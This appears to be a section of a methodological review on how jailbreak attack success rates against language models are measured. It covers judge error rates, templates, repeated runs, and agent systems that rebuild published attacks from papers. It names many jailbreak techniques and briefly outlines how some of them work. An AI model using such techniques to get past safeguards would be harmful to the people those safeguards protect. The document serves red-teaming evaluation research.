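HarmBench found that response length changed results by up to 30% under word-matching rules, which look for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A longer response has more room for such a phrase. Most current judges look for harmful content instead, but length still matters. Chao and colleagues instruct their judge to call a response unsafe only if it gives specific details, and a response cut off after 150 tokens may end before it reaches those details.

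Papers still have no common standard for response length. Some fix the number of tokens the target generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the complete response, up to the model's own end marker, because a real user would see all of it. This is the best default, especially for reasoning models, which might reach a short limit before they start the answer. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048.

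A team that has stored full responses can measure the effect of a token limit without generating new ones. Models produce text one token at a time, so the first 150 tokens of a stored response are what a 150-token limit would have produced, apart from rounding differences. The team can judge both the shortened and the full responses to see how much of a gap between two papers' results the limit could explain.

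### Dates, updates and withdrawn models

Some chat templates insert the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days send the model different text even if no one has edited a file. *AdversariaLLM* lists this as a cause of subtle inconsistencies but doesn't measure its effect on the ASR. A team can prevent it by replacing the automatic date with a fixed one.

Hosted models are harder to control because the hosting company chooses the template, number format and server software, even when the weights are public. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different providers, which such choices could explain. Chao and colleagues saw local and hosted runs differ by 1 to 3 points, or one to three verdicts in 100, mainly for Vicuna and Llama Guard. Batching alone might produce gaps of that size,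 so they are weak evidence of a real difference in setup. Chao and colleagues accept both kinds of run but prefer local ones.

Updates to closed models can have much larger effects. After releasing their prompts, Chao and colleagues saw GCG's ASR on OpenAI's GPT models drop to about 5% in a test on June 5, 2024. Their main results list 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, so if those are the earlier figures, almost the entire drop was on GPT-3.5. Outsiders can't confirm that safety patches caused the drop.

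The benchmark had specified dated versions of both models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview. If patches did cause the drop, the dated names didn't keep the service's behavior fixed. A provider can change the filters around a model without changing its weights. A dated name is still better than a general one, but it doesn't guarantee that later tests will run against the same system.

Providers can also withdraw a model. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, lost two of ten models when a provider changed its catalog. A team can still rescore its stored responses from a withdrawn model, but it can't test a new attack or defense on the model. A team can avoid this problem with open models by keeping its own copy of the weights.

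### Noise, bias and pinned versions

Noise varies from run to run and shrinks when a team averages over more requests or responses. Bias shifts the result in the same direction each time, so a larger sample only gives a more precise wrong answer. Pinning means fixing the exact version of the model, software, template and settings. It works well against some of these problems and does nothing for others:

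| Cause | Type | Effect of pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding that depends on the batch | Mostly noise | Little, unless the software is also batch-invariant and the hardware is the same |
| Template, system message, number format or response limit | Bias between teams | Removes the difference if both teams pin the same choice |
| Inserted date | Bias that changes over time | Removes it if the date is fixed too |
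| Impossible tokens, missing space or faulty batching | Bias caused by an error | Preserves the error |
| Update to a hosted model | Bias that changes over time | Helps only if the provider keeps the whole service fixed |
| Withdrawn model | Missing cells | Works only with a saved copy of the weights |

There may be no single correct template or system message, because real services use different ones. Pinning one makes two results comparable, but they apply only to that setup. A team that wants a broader conclusion has to test several setups and report the range, as Beyer and colleagues did.

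A bias can also distort comparisons between attacks within one grid, because it may not affect them all equally. Leaving out Llama 2's space token lowered GCG's ASR by 28 points, from 91% to 63%, but it wouldn't affect a fixed template, which doesn't optimize for an opening. If the template had a true ASR of 75%, the faulty grid would wrongly rank it above GCG. A second team with the same pinned code would get the same wrong ranking.

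## Repeated runs and audits of automated judges

Pinned code and settings remove many differences between teams, but the target model still samples its responses, and the judge may also sample its verdicts. Repeated runs show how much this sampling changes the ASR. They can't show whether the verdicts are correct, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### Repeating a test without changing it

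Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, which weakened their safeguards. They sent each model 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled. When they tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, the results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The judge ran at temperature 0, so the variation came from the target models. A researcher who relied on a single run could have reached a different conclusion.

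They also repeated the training with five random seeds. The widest range, among at least 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, was from 73% to 82% of requests fulfilled, across five models trained on the same data with the same settings. Random sampling of responses would typically produce a range of less than 5 points, so the training seed probably contributed. But some of the range may be chance, because it was the widest of so many.

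This matters for defenses that retrain the model. A grid usually contains only one trained copy of each such defense, and adding requests or responses doesn't reveal how a second copy would have performed. A difference of a few points between two trained defenses may therefore come from the training seeds. Seeds are less likely to explain large effects, such as the substantial increase in harmfulness after the extra training in all four pairings of model and dataset.

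Closed models can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models. Responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, so one model's repeatability is a poor guide to that of another from the same developer.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

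An attacker who can automate requests may try thousands of times, which is too many to run in every cell of the grid. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that predicts the ASR for many attempts from the results of fewer.

SABER gives each request its own probability of success per attempt and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero, so the ASR rises slowly with more attempts. Researchers make n attempts per request, estimate α from the number of successes on each one, and predict the any-of-N ASR:

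ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

Suppose 100 attempts break 70% of the requests and α is 0.4. The share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts should be 30% × 0.1^0.4, or about 12%, so the predicted ASR is 88%. In tests, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured any-of-1,000 ASR by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but either error is much smaller than the baseline's.

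Feng and colleagues found another ranking that depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per request against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt had a lower ASR than another attack, ADV-LLM, but with 15 attempts it had a higher one. However, SABER treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so any false successes also affect its predictions.

### Ten verdicts in a row

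In their main experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They counted a success only if all k verdicts were "harmful". Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking stayed the same.

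The paper's own results suggest that the drop in ASR measures how inconsistent the judge is, although the paper interprets it as evidence that jailbreak prompts often fail when repeated and that ordinary ASRs are therefore too high. When the judge ran at temperature 0, the ASR didn't fall at all, even though the target model was still sampling at random, so the ten verdicts must have been about the same response. Requiring unanimity doesn't correct the ASR either, because a judge that recognizes a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Averaging the verdicts would avoid this problem.

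The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In the results section, the ASR instead falls by 54 points, from 86% to 32%, for the Crescendo attack with ten verdicts. The fall is more plausible. If a random judge confirms a success with a probability of 90% per verdict, and all ten verdicts must confirm it, an ASR of 86% becomes 0.86 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

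The sample is also small. The test of different attack seeds used ten requests, so a single changed verdict moved the ASR by 10 points, and in one setup the ASR varied by 50 points between seeds. Yet the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests and five seeds, although the requests come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. If the intervals are based on 5,000 results when there were only 50, they are about ten times too narrow. With 50 results, an ASR of 80% has a Wilson interval from 67% to 89%. The stable order of the attacks therefore only weakly supports the paper's advice that rankings are safe whatever the number of verdicts.

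Random inconsistency in a judge's verdicts also matters less in larger samples, and it is a smaller problem than bias. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) ran one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times on the same 900 responses. The verdicts differed between runs on 12.1% of the responses, but the share labeled compliant stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. In a cell of 100 responses, inconsistency of this size would add a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, half as much as the choice of requests adds.

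### How judge errors enter the ASR

Let p be the true share of harmful responses in a cell. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it calls harmful. With one verdict per response, the ASR that a team observes is on average:

observed ASR = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR

For p = 20%, FNR = 10% and FPR = 5%, the observed ASR is 18% + 4% = 22%, which is close to the true rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If a strong defense lowers p to 1%, the same judge gives an observed ASR of 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 6%. This is about six times the true rate, because almost all the responses are harmless and the judge marks 5% of those as successes, so most of the recorded successes are false.

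False successes accumulate over repeated attempts, as in the earlier example of a judge that both guides the search and counts the successes. For an attack that never works, even an FPR of 1% gives this chance of at least one false success in 100 independent attempts:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless responses would therefore give a useless attack an ASR of 63%. At 1,000 attempts, the scale of SABER's predictions, an FPR of 0.1% gives the same result. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues want researchers who study attacks with many tries to account for the judge's FPR and check successes by hand.

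The 63% depends on the errors being independent. If all the errors instead fell on 10% of the requests, where the judge had an FPR of 10%, the overall FPR would still be 1%, but the ASR after 100 attempts would be about 10%. To estimate how much false positives inflate the ASR, a team needs to know how they are spread over requests as well as how common they are.

### An error rate that doesn't fit

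With known error rates, a team could solve the formula for p:

p = (observed ASR − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge, a group of language models, missed 16.4% of responses that violated the benchmark's standard and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. In the benchmark itself, the judge flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to attacks.

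These figures can't all describe the same responses. The observed ASR is a weighted average of FPR and 1 − FNR, so at the published rates it must fall between 37.9%, if no response is violating, and 83.6%, if all are. An observed ASR of 18.65% would require the true share of violating responses, p, to be −42%.

The paper's discussion explicitly describes the 37.9% as a share of non-violating responses. If it were instead the share of flagged responses that are actually harmless, the contradiction would disappear, because about 7 of the 18.65 points would be false and the rest could be real. More likely, the rates are correct for the responses used to calibrate the judge but don't transfer to the benchmark.

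The calibration set contains 859 responses to 15 requests, from 10 attacks and 12 models. The benchmark uses 264 requests and eight models, and two of its attacks don't appear in the calibration set. A judge's FPR depends on which harmless responses it is given, because evasive stories are harder to recognize as harmless than plain refusals. Suppose a judge never flags plain refusals but flags 60% of evasive responses. If 63% of the harmless responses in the calibration set are evasive, its FPR there is 38%. If only 15% are evasive in the benchmark, the same judge's FPR there is 9%.

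Maple and colleagues also used the calibration set to choose the judge from several candidates. That can't explain the mismatch, because choosing the candidate with the lowest error rates on a set usually makes its published rates too low, not too high.

They warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise. If the FNR of 16.4% holds, the formula gives a true ASR under attack of 22% with an FPR of 0, 12% with an FPR of 10%, and zero with an FPR of 18.65%. The calibration data do not determine which of these is closest.

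The human labels also add some uncertainty. Nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses, and their agreement on the final verdict was high, at 0.88. But it was only 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful behavior as acceptable, and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. A single reviewer labeled the other 819 responses, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

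### Comparing judges on the same responses

Researchers can compare judges without human labels by giving them identical responses. Beyer and colleagues did this with 5,269,564 responses from 10 attacks on 25 models. They compared HarmBench's classifier with the judge from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, which defines success more strictly. The ASRs differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% across models. The stricter definition alone would explain a uniform gap, but this gap varies, so the choice of judge can change which attack or model does best. When two judges apply the same definition of harm to a response and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

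Shen and colleagues compared three language-model judges with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the rule and the model judges was only 0.071 to 0.126, and the rule gave a higher ASR than the model judges for every type of harm, attack and defense.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The rule counts any response without a refusal phrase, while the model judges count only those they give the maximum score of 10. Suppose the rule flags 40 of 100 responses and a model judge flags 5, all of them among the 40. They agree on 65 responses but would be expected to agree on 59 by chance, so kappa is only 0.15. The low figures therefore show that the two methods aren't interchangeable, but not that either makes random errors.

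Bin Safi kept the definition fixed as well. Eight language models used the same instructions to sort 900 responses from Qwen2.5 7B into four classes, which were refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. These are the results for six of them:

| Judge | Not refused | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0% | 16.9% |
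| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.2% | 24.8% |

The judges report roughly similar numbers of non-refusals, but the compliance rates they report differ by a factor of almost 25. The Llama 3.1 8B judge found no compliance in 900 responses from a second target model, while the highest rate among the eight judges was 19.9%.

Llama 3.1 8B still agreed with Gemini, which served as the reference, on 78.0% of the responses from the second model. But a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%, the share that Gemini labeled as refusals. The errors were also repeatable. When Bin Safi sampled three verdicts per response from each of the three small judges, no judge's number of compliant responses changed by more than three. A team that checked only repeatability and overall agreement would have found little wrong.

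The small judges erred mostly by labeling compliant answers as evasion. Bin Safi attributes this to the judges' instructions, which mention fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, even though several attacks are designed to elicit harmful answers in those forms. Size doesn't fully explain the problem, because gpt-oss-20b labeled slightly more answers as compliant than gpt-oss-120b did. The results may not apply to classifiers trained for the task or to judges with only two classes.

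Human reviewers put compliance at 27.1% for the first target model and 28.2% for the second, higher than the rates from any automated judge. These estimates are rough, with an interval from 19% to 41% for the second model, but they suggest that the automated judges' higher rates are closer to the truth.

### Near chance on the hardest responses

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' responses to 100 HarmBench requests under five attacks. They conclude that automated judges do little better than chance in tests of jailbreak attacks, which is a broader claim than the labels support.

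To save effort, the human reviewers read only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful responses.) So almost four out of five flagged responses in this sample were false positives, even though the reviewers counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. The sample covers some attacks more heavily than others, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for a typical cell.

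The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless. They measured one judge, JailJudge, by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Chance is 0.5, so no threshold would make the judge reliable on these responses.

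The test leaves out everything that StrongREJECT's judge called safe, including nearly all plain refusals. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of a cell's 900 easy responses and 57% of its 100 hard ones. The judge's overall accuracy is then about 95%, which is consistent with the high agreement in earlier studies. But the hard responses matter more than their number suggests, because they include most of the possible successes.

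Schwinn and colleagues correct each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can send up to 10,000 altered copies of each request, had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction lowers the ASR too much if a request has several flagged responses, since only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Still, the 63% calculation would predict this reversal for the attack with the most attempts.

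### Whether shared errors cancel in rankings

A common reply to these audits is that absolute ASRs may be wrong, but that rankings survive if every cell has the same judge. For two cells with the same FNR and FPR, the formula supports this:

observed difference = (p₁ − p₂) · (1 − FNR − FPR)

The order stays the same as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, but the difference shrinks. With the rates that Maple and colleagues published, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6 points, and a team would need far more requests to detect it.

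Judge errors can distort the ratio between two models' violation rates even when the error rates are the same for both models. The MLCommons benchmark grades most models by dividing their violation rate by that of a reference model. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 20% and the reference has 5%. The ratio is 4, and the model is graded "Poor". If the judge has a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 10% each, the observed rates are 26% and 14%. The ratio falls to 1.9 and the grade rises to "Fair". Maple and colleagues expect relative grading to absorb errors that all systems share, but dividing by the reference rate doesn't remove false positives.

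The assumption of equal error rates often fails as well. In Bin Safi's data, with Gemini as the judge, an attack that puts requests in the past tense succeeded on 45 of 100 requests to the first target model, more than any other type, while attacks that ask the model to continue a document succeeded on 14. With Gemma 2 9B judging the same responses, the order reversed, with at most one success for the past-tense attack and at least five for document continuation.

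Judge errors also affect rankings of models. Beyer and colleagues reexamined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of a published chart, an automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of requests and Claude on 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's safety rate by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

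Extra training can also change how a model writes, and so how well a judge can assess it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that the same harmless training can appear to raise or lower a model's safety, depending on the benchmark and judge. Models trained to give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers may lose the ability to write coherent longer responses, which makes standard safety tests ineffective. Defenses that retrain the model could cause the same problem.

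Unequal attempt budgets also distort rankings, even if the judge has the same false positive rate (FPR) for every response, because each extra attempt is another chance of a false success. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attacked and plain requests, because responses to attacked requests are harder to assess. If the MLCommons judge's FPR is 5 points higher on those responses, that alone would account for about 4 of the 7.57 points by which attacks raised the violation rate.

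Rankings are therefore most trustworthy between cells with similar responses and equal budgets, and only when the gap between their scores exceeds any plausible difference in judge error.

### Several judges, human checks and class counts

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges, which takes little extra work once a team has stored the responses. If three judges each made errors on 10% of responses independently, a majority vote would be wrong on only 2.8%. But real judges make some of the same errors. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning of possible errors, but judges can also agree on a wrong label, so it's better to report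 each judge's ASR than only the vote.

Beyer and colleagues also propose checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. The example grid, with 10 attacks and 4 defenses, would then need 1,400 human labels, compared with 40,000 if people labeled 100 responses in every cell. But errors also depend on the target model, so a check on one target may not hold for another. Schwinn and colleagues report that, on plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the hard responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

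Which responses a reviewer checks matters as much as how many. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 300 responses, an ASR of 20%. A reviewer reads 50 flagged responses and finds 40 harmful, then reads 50 unflagged ones and finds 1 harmful. The estimated number of harmful responses is 60 × 0.8 + 240 × 0.02, or about 53, which gives a corrected ASR of 18%. Because this estimate uses the cell's own responses, it doesn't rely on error rates from a calibration set. But one harmful response in 50 is compatible with a true share of up to 11%, or about 26 missed successes among the 240 unflagged responses. Checking only the flagged responses would hide this uncertainty.

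Human reviewers need clear definitions too. In Bin Safi's study, two reviewers agreed on 85% of one sample and 79% of another. On responses that Gemini had labeled evasive, the human labels matched less than half the time. Borderline responses may need a second reviewer and a written rule, and the team should publish that rule with the ASR.

For attacks with many attempts, Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. In their sample, 22% of flagged responses were truly harmful. At that rate, ten flagged responses have a 92% chance of including at least one that is truly harmful, if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misinterprets the request, however, all ten may be false positives for the same reason, so someone still has to read a few of them.

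The easiest check is to publish how often the judge used each class. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 180 responses from the second target model as evasive and none as compliant, which would prompt most readers to look at the evasive ones. Bin Safi proposes a similar rule for teams with several judges. If at least one judge puts 10% or more of the responses in a class, the rule flags any judge that uses that class no more than a third as often as the judge that uses it second most. The rule excludes from the comparison any judge that does no better than always choosing the most common class, because one small model called 435 of 900 responses compliant and would have made the threshold too high.

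The rule caught all the collapsed judges on the three sets of responses where it applied. On a fourth set, no judge found compliance in more than 8.6% of responses, so the rule gave no result. Grid cells with strong defenses will often have compliance rates this low. Class counts also can't show whether a judge that flags the right number of responses has flagged the correct ones.

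## Attempts to reproduce published attack results

Judges, chat templates and random sampling can each change an ASR, so any of them can make one team's result differ from another team's published figure. Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce published figures for 30 attacks with Jailbreak Foundry, the system whose AI agents turn papers into runnable code. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

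### From a paper to running code

Jailbreak Foundry divides the work among three agents. A planner reads the paper, its appendices and any code the original authors released, and writes a detailed plan. A coder writes the attack from that plan. An auditor compares the code with the plan and sends the code back for changes until it finds no deviation or the allowed rounds run out. The harness then runs the attack with the paper's dataset, target model, attack parameters and, where feasible, judge.

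The auditor never runs the code. It is instructed not to read the paper or flag code that differs from the paper but matches the plan, so it can't catch the planner's mistakes, which can be serious. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner's model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, the ASR of GTA, an elaborate multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, it was 94%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a bad plan can hurt a reproduction more than having no plan.

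### A small average made of large differences

On average, the reproduced ASRs were 0.26 points higher than the published ones. This average is a poor measure of how close a typical reproduction came, because positive and negative differences cancel out. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and Fang and colleagues calculated a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points.

| Distance from the published ASR | Attacks |
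|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 13 |
| More than 2, up to 5 points | 5 |
| More than 5, up to 10 points | 6 |
| More than 10 points | 6 |

Fang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that the system usually matched the published rates. This is fair if a match means within 5 points, since 18 of the 30 attacks came that close, but not if it means within 2 points.

Three rows of their results table contain subtraction errors:

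| Attack | Published ASR | Reproduced ASR | Difference as printed | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

The mistake could be in the differences or in the ASRs. For QueryAttack, the difference is more likely to be wrong, since the conference slides by Fang and colleagues also give a published ASR of 82.2%. The mean difference is +0.26 and the mean absolute difference is 5.9 when calculated from the two ASR columns, but +0.41 and 5.7 when calculated from the printed differences. The two headline figures therefore seem to come from different columns. The errors are too small to change the overall conclusion.

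The table doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it's unclear how much of the 5.9-point average gap is due to chance. If each team had tested each attack on its own random sample of 50 requests, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points, and even the 16-point shortfall for an attack called ISA wouldn't be statistically significant. Chance explains less of the gap if both teams used the same requests, as they may often have done.

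The 15 attacks with published ASRs of 90% or more came out 3.2 points lower on average when reproduced, and the other 15 came out 3.7 points higher, so the differences largely cancel in the overall average. This would happen if some of the published figures were unusually high or low by luck, and an ASR near 100% also has little room to rise.

### Choices that push the average up

When an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published ASR, Fang and colleagues had a more persistent coding agent do an extra round of repair. They told the agent to explain why the ASR might be lower than the paper's and to close the gap. Of the six attacks that met this criterion, five improved, and the average shortfall across all six fell from 16.2 points to 7.6.

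The system made no such repairs to attacks that exceeded the published ASR, although four of them did so by more than 10 points. It also kept a repaired version whenever its ASR was at least as high as before, even if that was far above the published figure. The repairs raised ASR by an average of 8.6 points on 6 of the 30 attacks, which adds 1.7 points to the overall mean. Without them, the mean difference from the published ASR would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

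Some of that gain may come from chance rather than repairs. When an attack scores far below expectation, bad luck is probably part of the reason, so a second run would tend to score higher even with unchanged code. A large shortfall often means a bug, so the rule makes sense for a team that wants strong attacks for safety testing, but it biases a test of how well published results hold up.

Three of the original papers used human judges, but Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. For one of these attacks, HILL, the attack success rate was 92% with human judges and 87.8% with GPT-4o. The figures are close, but a lenient judge could make a weakened attack appear to match the original.

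The study also tests only one result per paper, usually for the most recent GPT model in the paper's main table. All but one of the 30 targets are GPT models, and the results table doesn't give a dated version for most of them. A close match under one setting doesn't mean the ASR will be similar under others. PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 was 62% in the original paper and 64% in the reproduction, but Chao and colleagues got 34% with their own requests, judge and dated version of GPT-4.

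### What the authors' code adds

Twenty-two of the 30 attacks came with usable code from their authors. To measure its value, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of these attacks from the paper alone. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Subtracting the reported gain for each attack from its ASR in the main table gives the following:

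| Attack | Published | Paper alone | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |

These individual gains average 20.8 points, while Fang and colleagues report 19.8. More importantly, the code brought only GTA closer to its published ASR and moved the other four attacks further from theirs. The choice of attacks exaggerates this pattern, because Fang and colleagues picked some of the five for having the largest gains over the published figures.

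Across all 30 attacks, having code also did not appear to improve accuracy. The attacks rebuilt with code missed the published ASR by 6.2 points on average, and those rebuilt from text alone missed by 5.2. However, the ASRs were on average 2.0 points too high with code and 4.5 points too low without it. The two groups contain different attacks, so the code may not be the only reason for this difference.

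Rebuilt attacks are stronger when the code is available because papers often leave out details that seem minor, such as default values, the number of retries, the exact message format and the required format of the model's answer. A single unmentioned retry can raise an ASR from 50% to 75%. Having the code helps most with attacks like GTA that need a lot of supporting code, and only a little with those that consist mainly of a template.

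A reimplementation that exceeds the published ASR has also failed to reproduce it. Fang and colleagues' version of SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words in the request, exceeded the published ASR by 20 points. They attribute this partly to stronger retries and fewer invalid prompts, so their version is probably a better attack than the original. Suppose a team tests a defense against the new version and gets an ASR of 68%. The defense appears useless if the team compares this with the published ASR, which is also 68%, but it lowers the new version's ASR by 20 points from the 88% measured without a defense.

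The same problem affects the agent tests, which count any drop in ASR as a loss of quality. Removing the planner lowered the ASR of the ReNeLLM attack from 72.4% to 58.0%. This counted as a loss, even though it brought the result within one percentage point of the published 58.9%.

As well as measuring ASR, Fang and colleagues compared the rebuilt code for four attacks with the original code on eight criteria, such as control flow and prompts, for a maximum of 16 points. All four passed. TrojFill scored 15 even though its ASR was 9.5 percentage points below the published figure, and ReNeLLM scored 13 with an ASR 13.5 percentage points above its published figure. Code can evidently be close to the original and still give a different result. For another attack, which rephrases requests in the past tense, they ran the original and rebuilt versions on three requests and got the same outcome each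 time.

The last comparison, between the rebuilt attack and the original code, is the most useful and would be worth running for all 22 attacks on full sets of requests. If the original code now gives 88% for SATA-MLM, the rebuilt attack is accurate and something else has changed, perhaps the target model. If it gives 68%, the agents changed the attack.

### Attacks on image generators

*PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to 11 attacks on text-to-image models. These attacks are harder to reproduce in one respect, because the result also depends on the image generator's settings, a filter that may block the image and a judge that interprets it. The agents therefore rebuild the evaluation as well as the attack, and people check the evaluation code.

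Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1%, but this is a signed mean, so positive and negative errors cancel. The mean absolute difference is 3.8 points. It is 1.4 points for the seven attacks with released code and 7.9 points for the four without. One attack, R2A, accounts for about half of the error in the second group, with an attack success rate of 73.9% instead of the published 90%. They attribute such gaps to unstated details such as random seeds and filter versions, but they don't test this explanation.

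One plausible reason code improved accuracy here but not in Jailbreak Foundry is that all 11 original tests used image models with downloadable weights, such as Stable Diffusion, which stay the same over time. Most of the text attacks targeted hosted GPT models, which can change. The contrast could also be a coincidence, because the group without code had only four attacks.

PixJail starts a repair when the reproduced ASR is too far above or below the published one, and it keeps the new version only if its ASR is at least as close to the published one as before. This avoids the upward bias, but a system that revises its code until the result agrees with a known answer is no longer an independent check on that answer. A stricter test would hide the published ASR from the system until the code was final.

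Even an accurate reproduction doesn't make results from different papers comparable. DACA, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the request, had the lowest published ASR of the 11 attacks, at 30%, and PixJail reproduced it at 28.3%. When Sheng and colleagues ran all the attacks with the same data, filters and judge, DACA had the highest ASR, at 94.5% on the same image model. JailFuzzer's ASR fell from 100% to 50.3%, partly because the original figure measured only whether the image got past the filter.

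### Why some published rates can't be matched

Maple and colleagues also failed to match some published ASRs when they prepared attacks for the MLCommons benchmark, even though they chose the settings with the highest ASRs on three test models. One reason they give is that papers define success differently and use different judges. They add that newer models may resist older attacks, and that an attack optimized for one model may transfer poorly to others.

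All of these explanations are plausible. GCG's ASRs in JailbreakBench were also lower than in earlier reports, and Chao and colleagues believe similar causes were mainly responsible, namely harder requests and a more conservative judge. Errors in code are another possibility, as the missing space token in tests of Llama 2 showed. But Maple and colleagues don't name the attacks or give the size of the gaps, so readers can't tell which explanation applies to which attack.

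### Open release or controlled access

MLCommons deliberately withholds its attacks, the prompts they produce, the code and the judge's configuration. JailbreakBench publishes its prompts, responses and judge, and Jailbreak Foundry publishes its code.

The best argument for openness is that it lets other people find mistakes. Anyone can recompute the differences in Jailbreak Foundry's table or read the rule that triggers repairs. Chao and colleagues started their archive because many papers had withheld their prompts, used private code or relied on online services that change over time. They also argue that the archive gave malicious users little, since the code for most attacks was already public, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models.

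These arguments apply less well to Jailbreak Foundry. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a workflow that automatically converts a paper into attack code, and a pipeline for processing recent papers. This makes new attacks available to people who couldn't have written the code themselves. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may lower the barrier to misuse, and say in their slides that they standardize measurement and don't publish operational recipes. That distinction is hard to maintain for software that writes working attacks.

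One argument for withholding attack material is that publication is irreversible. If an attack works on a model with downloadable weights, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have. Maple and colleagues therefore judge each release by the worst realistic harm it could cause. They also worry that developers could train models on public prompts or tune them to a public judge, which would improve scores without making the models safer in general. A possible example is in JailbreakBench, where a popular role-play template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and none to the two GPT models. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had blocked that specific template, in which case an ASR of zero would be weak evidence that the models resist slightly different attacks.

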